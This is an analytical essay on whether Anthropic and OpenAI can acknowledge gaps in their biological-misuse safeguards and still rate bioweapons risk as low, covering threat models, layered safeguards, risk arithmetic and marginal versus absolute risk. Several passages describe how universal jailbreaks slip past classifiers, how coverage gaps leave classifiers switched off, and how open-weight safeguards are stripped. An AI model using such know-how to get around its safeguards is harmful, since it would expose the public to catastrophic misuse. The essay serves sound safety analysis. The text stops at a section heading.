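# Can an AI Developer Admit Gaps in Its Safeguards and Still Conclude That Bioweapons Risk Is Low?

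## How developers assess and guard against biological misuse

Companies that build large language models, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), test whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon. They publish the results with a description of their safeguards, and some add a risk verdict, which is an overall rating of the remaining danger, such as "low" or "very low". Anthropic and OpenAI have both judged their safeguards good enough to release models that they treat as potentially dangerous in biology. Both have also published evidence that individual safeguards sometimes fail. Whether a developer can hold both positions without contradiction depends largely on how it expects an attack to happen and what each safeguard is for.

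The worry is uplift, which is how much a model's help raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would otherwise use. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds little. Anthropic argued in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that a capable model offers more because it can sort reliable information from unreliable and assist as the work proceeds, whereas web pages contradict one another and cannot help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong.

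### Two threat models

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what steps they would take, and where an AI model would help them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, sets out two threat models for chemical and biological weapons.

One threat scenario involves novices and known weapons. Individuals or small groups with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, and a model might help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree produce an agent that others have made before as well as an expert could. Past attacks with such weapons have been rare and their casualties limited, but Anthropic prioritises the scenario because the possible harm is so large, defences are hard to build and there may be no warning.

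The other covers better-resourced teams and novel weapons designed to do more damage than anything seen so far. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's current rules for managing catastrophic risk, gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The model would help with ideas and design, much as a group of world-class specialists would. For harm to occur, someone would have to try to build such a weapon in breach of international agreements and succeed, and the weapon would then have to be released, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic thought each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. It also conceded that it had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most.

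OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats novices working with known threats as the main risk pathway. It adds a scenario that outside specialists had raised, in which experts use a model to create, modify and deploy known threats. Anthropic gives the expert scenario less weight because it assumes that a well-resourced group could make a known weapon without AI. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 document, the blogger thezvi objected that making a feasible task much easier still matters. The objection seems fair, since a group that could succeed unaided may still be more likely to try if the work takes less time and fewer people.

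Both companies prioritise biology over chemistry, and Anthropic gives the highest priority to agents that could start a pandemic. A contagious pathogen can harm people far from where it is released, whereas a chemical attack stays local. A chemical attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic toll, and each would give the authorities a chance to intervene. The argument also rests on expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its cost. Anthropic cites an estimate of about $16 trillion for COVID-19's total harm to the United States. If a comparable event had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss would be $160 billion a year in the United States alone, even if nobody succeeded in causing one for decades.

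Nuclear and radiological weapons depend on scarce materials, which no chatbot can supply. Knowledge and skill are a larger part of the difficulty of making biological weapons, and Anthropic pointed out that cheaper materials and standard laboratory equipment have already lowered some physical barriers.

### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Developers commit in advance to stronger safeguards for any model that reaches a specified level of capability, rather than putting their strictest protections on every model. Anthropic calls this an "if-then" commitment.

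Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known weapons, and a model reaches it when it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make one. CB-2 covers novel weapons and requires a model that can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity now limits such projects. OpenAI's equivalent of CB-1 is High capability, which a model reaches when it may meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Safeguards must then be in place before release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a "critical capability level" for models that could give actors with limited resources substantial help towards a mass-casualty attack using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

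At CB-1, Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are stricter deployment and security safeguards than those on its older models. At CB-2, under its current policy, it would extend protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 from models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to only those that can stand in for scarce experts (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but could, without safeguards, significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. In its *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic placed that model, too, above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

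### The layers of protection

Developers arrange their safeguards in layers, so that an attacker who gets through one still meets another.

Refusal training is the innermost layer. The developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests, which works against people who simply ask but works poorly against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model so that it ignores its training. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that get past safeguards for most questions in a subject without making the answers much worse. Anthropic acknowledged that many of these are public knowledge and defeat the refusals of most current models. OpenAI tested how well training alone protected its ChatGPT agent, using difficult prompts from red teamers (testers who play the attacker) with PhDs relevant to biosafety. The model responded safely about 88 per cent of the time, leaving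 the other layers to catch the rest.

Developers also use real-time classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block those judged dangerous, in case refusal training fails. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company makes them. Staff write a "constitution" that sorts uses into prohibited, permissible but relevant to weapons, and clearly harmless. A model then generates sample exchanges in each category, and the classifier learns from them. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out anything related to biology and a slower reasoning model to determine whether the user may see it. OpenAI set the fast classifier to catch at least 95 per cent of biology-related content in tests, so up to one item in twenty could pass without the second check.

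Developers try to make a classifier strict enough to block dangerous material but not so strict that it blocks students and doctors. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, with a classifier that diverted almost every biology question to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier, introduced in August 2026, cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in testing but still diverted questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

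Account monitoring is meant to catch persistent users whose individual questions may look innocent. OpenAI scans conversations automatically, has specialists in biological threats review suspicious ones, bans offenders and tries to stop them from returning under new accounts. Anthropic also monitors its platforms for misuse, and in May 2025 it described an additional tool, offline monitoring, in which slower, more accurate classifiers review past traffic. The company called it an important backstop, partly because it would show how often the real-time classifiers were failing. By February 2026 Anthropic had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it found the results too hard to act on. That may have been a sensible use of staff time, but it left the company with less direct evidence about what its classifiers were missing in ordinary use.

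Some researchers, such as vaccine developers, need answers that a classifier blocks. An AI developer can vet these users and exempt them, while keeping the classifier strict for everyone else. The vetting is meant to stop attackers from posing as legitimate customers, and monitoring for leaked credentials is meant to stop them from using a real customer's access. In February 2026 Anthropic allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions and had granted a few hundred to other users. It also had a separate version of Claude, for holders of US security clearances, that ran without the classifiers. When OpenAI described its trusted access programme in 2025, it planned to give approved customers detailed answers on ambiguous topics and still block anything plainly about weapons.

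Bug bounties pay outsiders to find and report jailbreaks, so that the developer learns of a weakness before an attacker exploits it. Anthropic offers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which participants must demonstrate on a set of eight harmful biology questions. The program averaged more than 100 active participants a month after May 2025. Anthropic also hires firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks in circulation.

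A reported jailbreak remains usable until it is fixed, so developers try to respond quickly. In May 2025, Anthropic said it aimed to reinforce its classifiers "within days to weeks", depending on the severity of the threat. One technique is to have a model generate many variations of the reported attack and train the classifier on them, so that it also blocks similar attacks. OpenAI has a team that reproduces each reported jailbreak, patches the automated systems and decides whether the model needs retraining.

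The last layer protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole them could run the model privately, without classifiers or account monitoring. Anthropic's measures include limits on how quickly data can leave its systems and a requirement that two people authorise sensitive actions. The company designed these measures to stop most attackers, but does not claim they would stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed groups.

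These layers can fail in two ways. A missed detection occurs when a safeguard is running but fails to recognise something it should block, as in a successful jailbreak. A coverage gap is a route, product or period in which the safeguard is not running. Bug bounty participants attack a system whose classifier is switched on, so they find missed detections but reveal very little about coverage gaps.

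### Where the verdicts appear

Developers report on this in several kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and deals mainly with what the model can do and how it behaves in tests. A safeguards report explains why the protections are sufficient. It resembles what engineers call a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic published a safeguards report in May 2025. OpenAI keeps its full report internal and prints a summary in the system card. Its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such matters internally, used the full report to find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group judged that the safeguards pass but did not rate the remaining risk, so its finding does not translate directly into Anthropic's "low" or "very low".

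Anthropic's Risk Reports have a wider scope. Under the company's policy, they appear every three to six months and cover all its public models and some internal ones. Each report assesses capabilities and safeguards together and gives a verdict for each threat model. The verdict covers both marginal risk, which is the risk one developer's models add to that already posed by other developers' models, and absolute risk, which Anthropic uses to mean the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The company's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, and a redacted version is published. External review is required only in limited circumstances.

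### From May 2025 to August 2026

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI used similar reasoning on 17 July 2025, when it designated ChatGPT agent as its first High model in biology. It had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice do severe harm, but its earlier models had come close to the threshold, and it judged that a series of small improvements could be enough to cross it.

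In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy and published its first Risk Report. It published the second on 14 August. According to a trade-press article, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in the second report that for about eleven months, starting in May 2025, its bioweapon classifiers had not run on the platforms its contractors use. This gap was still open when the first report came out. That report had rated the risk from Anthropic's models as "very low", and Anthropic has since revised its rating for that time to "low".

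The February report itself disclosed a weakness in Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for its ASL-3 classifiers in public circulation, but bug bounty participants and outside red teamers had found some privately. The company had fixed all but the most recent, and wrote that these jailbreaks "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". The ASL-3 standard called for rapid repair as one of its protections, so Anthropic was admitting that a safeguard it relied on had fallen short, and that some people outside the company had known ways past its classifiers for longer than it intended. In the same chapter, it rated its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

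## What a verdict of low risk claims

When a developer calls a risk "low", it may mean that a catastrophe is improbable. It may mean that the expected harm is small, which is harder to show, because an improbable event can still have a large expected harm if it would kill millions of people. It may mean that its models add little to the danger that would exist without them, however large that is. Or it may mean that the risk is small enough to accept in return for the model's benefits.

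A gap in the safeguards affects each of these differently. Suppose attackers can bypass a classifier for a month before the developer fixes it. The chance of a catastrophe may stay tiny, because very few people want to cause one and most of them would fail. But a pandemic does so much damage that even a tiny increase in its probability could have an expected cost of billions of dollars. If an attacker could get the same answers from another developer's model, the gap has added almost nothing to the risk. Whether the developer should have tolerated the gap depends on how much a stricter classifier would have hindered its other users.

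### What Anthropic's ratings refer to

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel ones "low", with "substantial uncertainty". According to a summary published by Webull, a stockbroker, in August it rated both "low" and again stressed its uncertainty about novel weapons.

Anthropic does not appear to define "low" or "very low" risk. The February table of verdicts and the weapons chapters behind it attach no probability, cost or death toll to either term. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk assessment for each threat but sets no scale for it. thezvi complained that the August document also had no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", which left its conclusion "kind of vibey".

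Anthropic evidently treats "very low" as a better rating than "low", although the February summary also uses "low" loosely to cover all the threats together. Uncertainty alone can change the rating. In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (the danger that its models pursue harmful aims of their own) from "very low" to "low", while saying that its arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating, as The Next Web reported. So "low" can mean a somewhat larger danger, or the same danger estimated with less confidence.

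In its February wording, Anthropic rated the "contribution to catastrophic risk" from its own models, after safeguards. It judged acceptability separately, concluding that its work passed a "societal cost-benefit test". The wording doesn't specify whether the contribution is to the probability of a catastrophe or to the expected harm. Anthropic said it uses expected damages to choose which threats to study, sometimes through rough estimates and sometimes through informal reasoning. In the chapter that rates the risk from known weapons "very low", it wrote that a biological attack would be bad enough "to make the expected harm substantial", even if attempts were rare.

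Those two statements are consistent if the expected harm from bioterrorism in general is substantial and Anthropic's safeguarded models add very little to it. However, Anthropic did not publish a calculation connecting them. In August it defined risk as expected harm, but only in the chapter on misalignment. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the chapter on chemical and biological weapons as less formalised. Anthropic's figures for novel weapons in that chapter are probabilities. The biological verdicts most naturally mean that Anthropic's models, with their safeguards, only slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. Readers have to work out for themselves how much expected harm that represents.

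### From a small probability to a large expected cost

An unlikely event can still have a large expected cost. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so a 1 per cent yearly chance of an equally costly event has an expected cost of $160 billion a year, even though there is about a 90 per cent chance of a decade passing without one. The estimate ranges from $10 trillion to $22 trillion, which puts the expected cost between $100 billion and $220 billion a year. Anthropic also cited an International Monetary Fund projection that the world would lose $28 trillion in output between 2020 and 2025. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a loss that size has an expected cost of $280 billion a year worldwide, not counting the deaths.

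These figures describe the whole threat, but a model accounts only for the increase it causes. If it raised the yearly chance from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, it would add $16 billion a year to the expected American cost. Anthropic acknowledged that the share of damage attributable to AI would depend on how much the model had helped and what the attacker would have done without it.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) that Anthropic cites, estimates such an increase. It considers a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with science and engineering degrees to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Drawing on historical cases and expert judgement, it estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 per cent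 to 1.0 per cent. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. GovAI's web summary of the report gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, with about 10,000 expected deaths and $120 billion in damage. The two estimates are closer than one would expect for a problem this uncertain, but they use the same method and so probably share its errors.

The GovAI report says that safeguards could reduce the risk considerably. By its figures, safeguards that prevented 90 per cent of the increase would still leave about 1,200 expected deaths and $10 billion a year, and safeguards that prevented 99 per cent would leave about 120 deaths and $1 billion. A developer could reasonably call the probability of an epidemic low in either case, but it would have more trouble calling 1,200 expected deaths a year "very low" harm.

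A pandemic could also be worse than COVID-19. RAND (2026), an American research organisation, designed its biosecurity strategy for events at least ten times as large as that pandemic. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, noted that COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by confirmed count, whereas the 1918 influenza killed an estimated 50 to 100 million. An event ten times as damaging as COVID-19 would have to be one-tenth as likely to have the same expected harm.

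### The August estimate for novel weapons

Anthropic's August Risk Report gives probability ranges for a catastrophe caused by a novel weapon. thezvi sets them out in three steps: an actor tries to develop such a weapon, the attempt succeeds, and someone uses the weapon or it escapes. The totals cover a decade.

| Step | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| A given actor tries | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
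| The weapon is used or escapes within a decade | 5% | 20% |
| The three multiplied together | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Anthropic's stated total | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 50 |

The stated totals are ten times the products at both ends of the range. Most likely, the ranges apply to each actor and Anthropic assumed about ten actors, although several attempts by each of a few actors would have a similar effect. thezvi asked how many actors and attempts the estimate allowed for, which matters because twenty actors would double the total.

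The stated range, spread evenly over the decade, is a yearly chance of between 0.0005 and 0.2 per cent. At those odds, an event as costly as COVID-19 has an expected cost to the United States of $80 million to $32 billion a year. But Anthropic expects that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage. At ten times the damage, the range becomes $800 million to $320 billion a year, and the high end is twice the expected cost of a 1 per cent yearly chance of another COVID-19.

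The average of a range this wide is much closer to the top than it might appear. If 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 were equally likely to be right, the average chance would be about 1 in 100 per decade. Using their geometric mean, 1 in 1,000, would understate the expected harm tenfold.

It is also unclear whether the ranges include help from AI. thezvi asked whether an attempt's chance of success should depend on how much help a model gives. At the high end, the total is 2 per cent per decade, with a 10 per cent success rate. If that rate is for teams working without AI, and a model doubled it, the total would rise to about 4 per cent and the model would add 2 percentage points. If the rate already includes AI's help, and unaided teams would succeed only 5 per cent of the time, the model would account for 1 of the 2 percentage points. Neither figure is Anthropic's own contribution, because attackers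 might be using another company's model and Anthropic's safeguards might stop them. The ranges are Anthropic's estimate of how likely the scenario is, and they do not show how it reached its verdict of "low".

thezvi thought two of the three estimates too low, those for an attempt and for use. He distrusts arguments that a disaster is unlikely because several unlikely things must all happen, and this one has only three steps. He thought that large states would be much more likely to try if they believed they could succeed. He found the 5 to 20 per cent chance of use far too low, particularly for accidents, given the historical record. He also objected to treating 1 in 50 as the upper limit when the whole model could be wrong.

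For example, suppose Anthropic is 90 per cent confident in its highest estimate of 0.2 per cent a year, and there is a 10 per cent chance that it has misjudged the problem and the true figure is 2 per cent. The combined chance is then 0.38 per cent a year, nearly double its highest estimate.

There is evidence that some actors are already trying to use AI to develop biological weapons. In explaining its biology safeguards, Anthropic cited a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September 2026, The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quoted Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who had reviewed Anthropic's misuse findings before publication and called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using leading AI models.

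The evidence does not refute the 1 to 10 per cent range, because a state weapons programme may not be trying to design something worse than COVID-19, and a government has reason to avoid a contagious weapon that could kill its own citizens. But if even one actor is certain to try, Anthropic's other figures imply a chance of 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 per decade from that actor alone. A single known attempt would match the top of the range Anthropic gave for all actors combined.

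Despite his objections, thezvi accepted "low, but not negligible" as a reasonable rating of biological risk for now. He also thought a 2 per cent chance per decade made the risk extremely important to contain. These positions are consistent if "low" refers to probability.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the estimated danger with every developer's models available, minus the estimated danger with one developer's models removed. Anthropic's February Risk Report uses "absolute risk" to mean the risk in an imagined industry of companies like Anthropic. The company's scaling policy also describes absolute risk as the risk that remains after Anthropic's own mitigations.

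Neither is the total risk from AI as it exists. If other companies have weaker safeguards than Anthropic, an industry made up of companies like Anthropic would be safer than the real one. Anthropic's absolute risk could then be low while the total risk was high.

A simple defence of an imperfect safeguard is that the gaps in it add little marginal risk. Some companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. If one of these gives as much help with biological weapons as a closed model such as Claude, and attackers can easily remove its refusals, a gap in Claude's classifier gives them little they did not already have.

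There is strong evidence that safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove. Guerra and colleagues at RAND tested several of these models and found that removing their safeguards was trivial, cheap and within reach of many capable actors. They also found the models' capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that safeguards on open-weight models are much easier to remove than those on closed models, whether by further training or by deleting the protective code.

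It is less clear that open-weight models can give the same help. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind leading American models on biological and cyber tasks. It refused none of the potentially dangerous biology tasks. CAISI (2026), the US government centre that evaluates AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 trailed the American frontier and was roughly level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot ranked its own Kimi K3 behind the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

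A lag of a few months could still be costly. Suppose a new closed model would raise the yearly chance of a COVID-scale attack by 1 percentage point if attackers had free use of it, and open models take six months to catch up. A safeguard gap that gave attackers free use for those six months would add half a percentage point to the chance of an attack, or $80 billion in expected harm to the United States. The open-weight defence is therefore weakest for the newest models. It is stronger for older models and for known weapons, where a somewhat less capable model may do just as well.

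Developers also lack a good measure of what open models can do. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of their proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. A developer that claims to add little to the existing danger therefore often has to guess how large that danger is.

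Open-weight models can make gaps in closed models' safeguards more serious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are harder to probe directly because their owners monitor them.

### Ten developers who each add almost nothing

Even when measured perfectly, each developer's marginal risk can be small while the combined risk is large. Suppose ten developers offer equally capable models, and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards on any one of them. The attacker needs to succeed only once. If the chances are independent, the probability of getting help from at least one model is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. If one developer shuts down, the probability falls only to 1 − 0.5⁹, or 99.8 per cent. Every developer can truthfully say that it adds only about a tenth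 of a percentage point over the other nine, even though the ten together raise the attacker's chance of getting help from zero to 99.9 per cent.

Suppose also that an attacker who gets this help raises the yearly chance of a COVID-scale event by 1 percentage point. Together, the ten developers then add about $160 billion a year to expected harm in the United States. Each developer's marginal contribution is about $156 million, so the ten marginal contributions total less than $1.6 billion and leave out about 99 per cent of the harm.

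If one developer improves its safeguards so that an attacker has only a 1 per cent chance of getting past them, the attacker's overall chance stays at about 99.8 per cent. The developer's marginal risk is practically zero. Its absolute risk in Anthropic's sense is also fairly low, because if all ten developers had safeguards this good, the attacker would get help only about 10 per cent of the time, and the expected cost would be roughly $15 billion a year. With the other nine unchanged, the actual expected cost is still about $160 billion a year.

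The same thing can happen over time, when each new model is compared with those already available. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) gives OpenAI's reasoning before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. OpenAI assumed that attackers would train the models to stop refusing harmful requests, and judged that the altered models would add little to the biological capabilities of existing open models. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten releases in a row each raised the risk by 5 per cent, the total would rise by 63 per cent, even though no single increase looked important.

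Marginal risk is useful for estimating what would happen if one developer withdrew and the others carried on as before. But its withdrawal might also change what the others do. Anthropic conceded in February that its work may speed up other developers, who can train on its models' answers without permission, copy its methods or attract investment because of its success. Those developers might build models with similar dangers and weaker safeguards. Anthropic called this a meaningful caveat to its conclusions about low risk, and said it did not know whether the overall effect was good or bad.

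### Anthropic's reply is to report both

Anthropic does not rest its verdict on what other companies' models can do. In February it said that its ratings for known and novel weapons held for both marginal and absolute risk. If that is right, Anthropic does not need to cite open-weight models to excuse the gaps in its safeguards. The ten-developer problem, in which each company adds only a little to a large total risk, would not arise in the same way either, because the total risk from an industry of companies like Anthropic would then be low.

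In the policy behind the Risk Reports, Anthropic also promises to disclose when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If it judges the absolute risk to be high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe the benefits and what it has done to press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the Risk Report.

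Anthropic introduced this arrangement after dropping its previous policy's commitment to reduce its own absolute risk to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now argues that a careful developer that pauses alone may leave AI development to less careful ones and make the world less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* interprets the reporting of both measures as a way for the company to signal when it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptable.

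This is a better answer than marginal risk alone, but the February report gives little support for the claim about absolute risk. For each type of weapon, Anthropic rates the marginal risk and says it believes the same rating holds for an industry of similar companies. It does not calculate how ten imperfect sets of safeguards would combine. Attackers would have more systems to try, and a mistake that goes uncorrected for months at one company could exist at several at once. The extra protections also depend on Anthropic deciding that absolute risk is "high", another word without a published definition.

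### Low enough to accept

A risk can be acceptable without being low. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, a LessWrong post, estimates that open-weight models able to help amateurs make biological weapons might cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year. Few readers would call that risk low, and the post does not. It still judges that the benefits of these models would be greater because open models would, in its view, reduce the risk of humans losing control of more advanced AI. OpenAI's finding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk is also a judgement about what is acceptable.

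In February Anthropic judged the risks acceptable mainly because it judged them to be low. The benefits it listed were using AI for especially valuable purposes, developing safety practices that other companies could adopt, and informing the public and policymakers. It did not estimate the size of these benefits, and said they would matter more to its case if the risks rose. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in August, thezvi saw some merit in these claims but observed that the company could not be objective about whether its own work should continue.

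The benefits of Anthropic's models already mattered more in its February assessment of novel weapons. It had not extended its strict classifiers to every use that might contribute to such a weapon, and the only mitigation it listed was continued monitoring of capabilities. It rated the risk "low" because it thought its models were not yet capable enough to help. But it doubted that it could reduce the risk to "very low" without losing too much of that benefit, since classifiers that covered every relevant use could block valuable research in the life sciences.

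Benefits can reasonably justify leaving some gaps open, provided the benefits depend on those gaps. If a classifier misses some dangerous questions because a stricter one would obstruct vaccine research, the benefit to that research can be weighed against the risk. But there is no such benefit when someone has left a classifier switched off by mistake, so even a very small risk isn't worth accepting if the developer can easily turn it back on.

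## How a known gap can be compatible with low risk

For a model to cause a catastrophe, someone has to attempt an attack, get past the safeguards for long enough to receive real help, and succeed because of that help. The expected number of catastrophes a year due to the model is therefore roughly

N × g × d

where N is the number of serious attempts each year, g is the chance that an attacker gets sustained, unblocked help, and d is the amount by which such help raises the attacker's chance of success. A gap in the safeguards raises g. If N or d is small enough, the product can stay small anyway.

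Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose there are two serious attempts a year, and a successful attack kills a million people.

| | g | d | Catastrophes a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable model, safeguards working | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Capable model, large gap | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Weaker model, safeguards working | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 10 |
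| Weaker model, large gap | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 100 |

The gap multiplies the risk by ten for either model. But the weaker model with the gap still has only a tenth of the risk of the capable model without it. The weaker model's developer could admit to a serious gap and correctly say that a catastrophe was very unlikely.

For the capable model, the gap adds 9,000 expected deaths a year. Calling the risk "low" might still be justified if "low" refers to probability, but probably not if it refers to expected harm.

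### What the formula leaves out

Terrorism researchers similarly treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence in general, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to AI in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They multiply the expected number of attempts by the average chance of success and by the damage a success would do, both with and without an AI assistant available. The difference between the two results is the harm due to the assistant.

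Their model represents safeguards more realistically than a single number can. Safeguards often delay attackers without stopping them, and some attackers give up when the work takes too long. Suppose a project needs 50 answers and an attacker can use ten a day. Without safeguards, the project takes five days. If getting each answer past the classifier takes another day, the project takes 55 days, and someone willing to spend only a month will drop out. But if the attacker can find a universal jailbreak in 20 days, the project takes 25 days and goes ahead. Anyone who copies the jailbreak needs only five days. In this version, g is the share of attackers who would persist despite the delay.

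Multiplying three averages can also give the wrong answer when the factors are related. Suppose one of the two yearly attackers is skilled, with a 10 per cent chance of getting past the safeguards and an uplift of 2 percentage points, while the other cannot get past them and would gain nothing from the help. The averages are still 5 per cent and 1 percentage point, which give 0.001 catastrophes a year. The correct figure is 0.002, because the attacker most likely to get help is also the one who can use it. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, warned that weaknesses in such formulas can lead governments to spend money on the wrong defences.

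A gap may raise N as well as g. If a jailbreak became widely known, it might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. Clymer and colleagues assume for simplicity that this does not happen. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* assumes that more people try when AI is more capable. In its scenario with a highly capable AI system, the share of science and engineering graduates who would try to make a virus in a given year doubles, from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million. A gap changes g alone if would-be attackers don't hear about it, or wouldn't change their plans if they did.

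### How different limitations affect g

The effect of a missed detection depends on whether the attacker can repeat it. If a classifier misses one dangerous question because of an odd phrasing, the attacker gets one answer, but if the same trick keeps working on later questions, the attacker gets the sustained help that g measures.

A coverage gap gives unblocked help to anyone who reaches the unprotected route while it is open, so the risk depends mainly on who can reach it. If 2 per cent of attackers could get into an unprotected platform and the rest had the usual 5 per cent chance of getting unblocked help elsewhere, g would rise only to about 0.07. If the platform were open to the public, g could approach 1. In February Anthropic wrote that it would consider a period with its output classifiers down worse than one with universal jailbreaks available. That seems right, since jailbreaks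 often make a model's answers worse and a missing classifier does not.

How much slow repair matters depends on how long an attacker needs help. If a gap stays open for one month each year and attackers' projects take six months, about 58 per cent of projects will overlap with the gap. Attackers in those projects could use it if they need the model for only one session, at any point in the project. The gap alone is too short for attackers who need help throughout a three-month stretch.

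Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to work out how fast a developer must react when its safeguards fail. In the simulation, attackers begin projects at random times, and then a universal jailbreak defeats all the safeguards at once. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit they set, so a developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within one month has time to spare. The three-month figure comes from illustrative inputs, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that one month would be too slow if an attacker could do serious harm within days of getting access.

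A developer does not know g for a surface it has not tested, such as an internal tool or a partner's platform. Anthropic sends identical test prompts to its own platform and to the Amazon and Google clouds to check that all three block the same material. This can reveal a classifier that works on one platform but not another, but it can't reveal that a classifier is missing from a fourth platform left off the test list.

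Unknown gaps are even harder to assess, but an estimate can allow for them. Suppose a developer estimates g at 0.05 but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an undiscovered gap has raised it to 0.5. The expected value of g is then 0.095, so the possibility of such a gap nearly doubles the expected risk.

### Why average block rates mislead

A classifier's average block rate is the share of dangerous requests it stops. This rate can be a very poor guide to g, because an attacker needs many answers and can choose how to ask for them.

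Suppose a classifier lets through 5 per cent of dangerous requests at random, and an attacker needs answers to 50 different requests. The chance of getting all 50 on the first attempt is 0.05⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10⁶⁵. An attacker who kept retrying would need about 20 attempts per answer, or about 1,000 in total. The classifier would block about 950 of these, and each block would give the developer another chance to notice the account and ban it.

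A universal jailbreak, however, lets all 50 requests through. It may barely affect the average if few test requests use it. An attacker, unlike a random fault in a machine, can search for the method that works and use it every time.

The same average success rate can describe very different levels of danger. If 20 testers each try to get answers to 50 harmful questions and succeed 5 per cent of the time overall, each tester may have got two or three answers, with none coming close to completing the project. Or 19 may have got nothing while one got all 50. In that second case, g is about 0.05 if real attackers resemble the testers and work alone, but it could be close to 1 if the successful attacker posts the method online.

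For this reason, Clymer and colleagues recommend plotting a separate curve for each tester, showing the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent getting around the safeguards. They grade each answer by how helpful it is compared with an unprotected model's answer. A universal jailbreak would appear as a long, almost flat stretch followed by a sudden rise. Anthropic's bug bounty also pays more for jailbreaks that are more universal.

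### Layers that fail together

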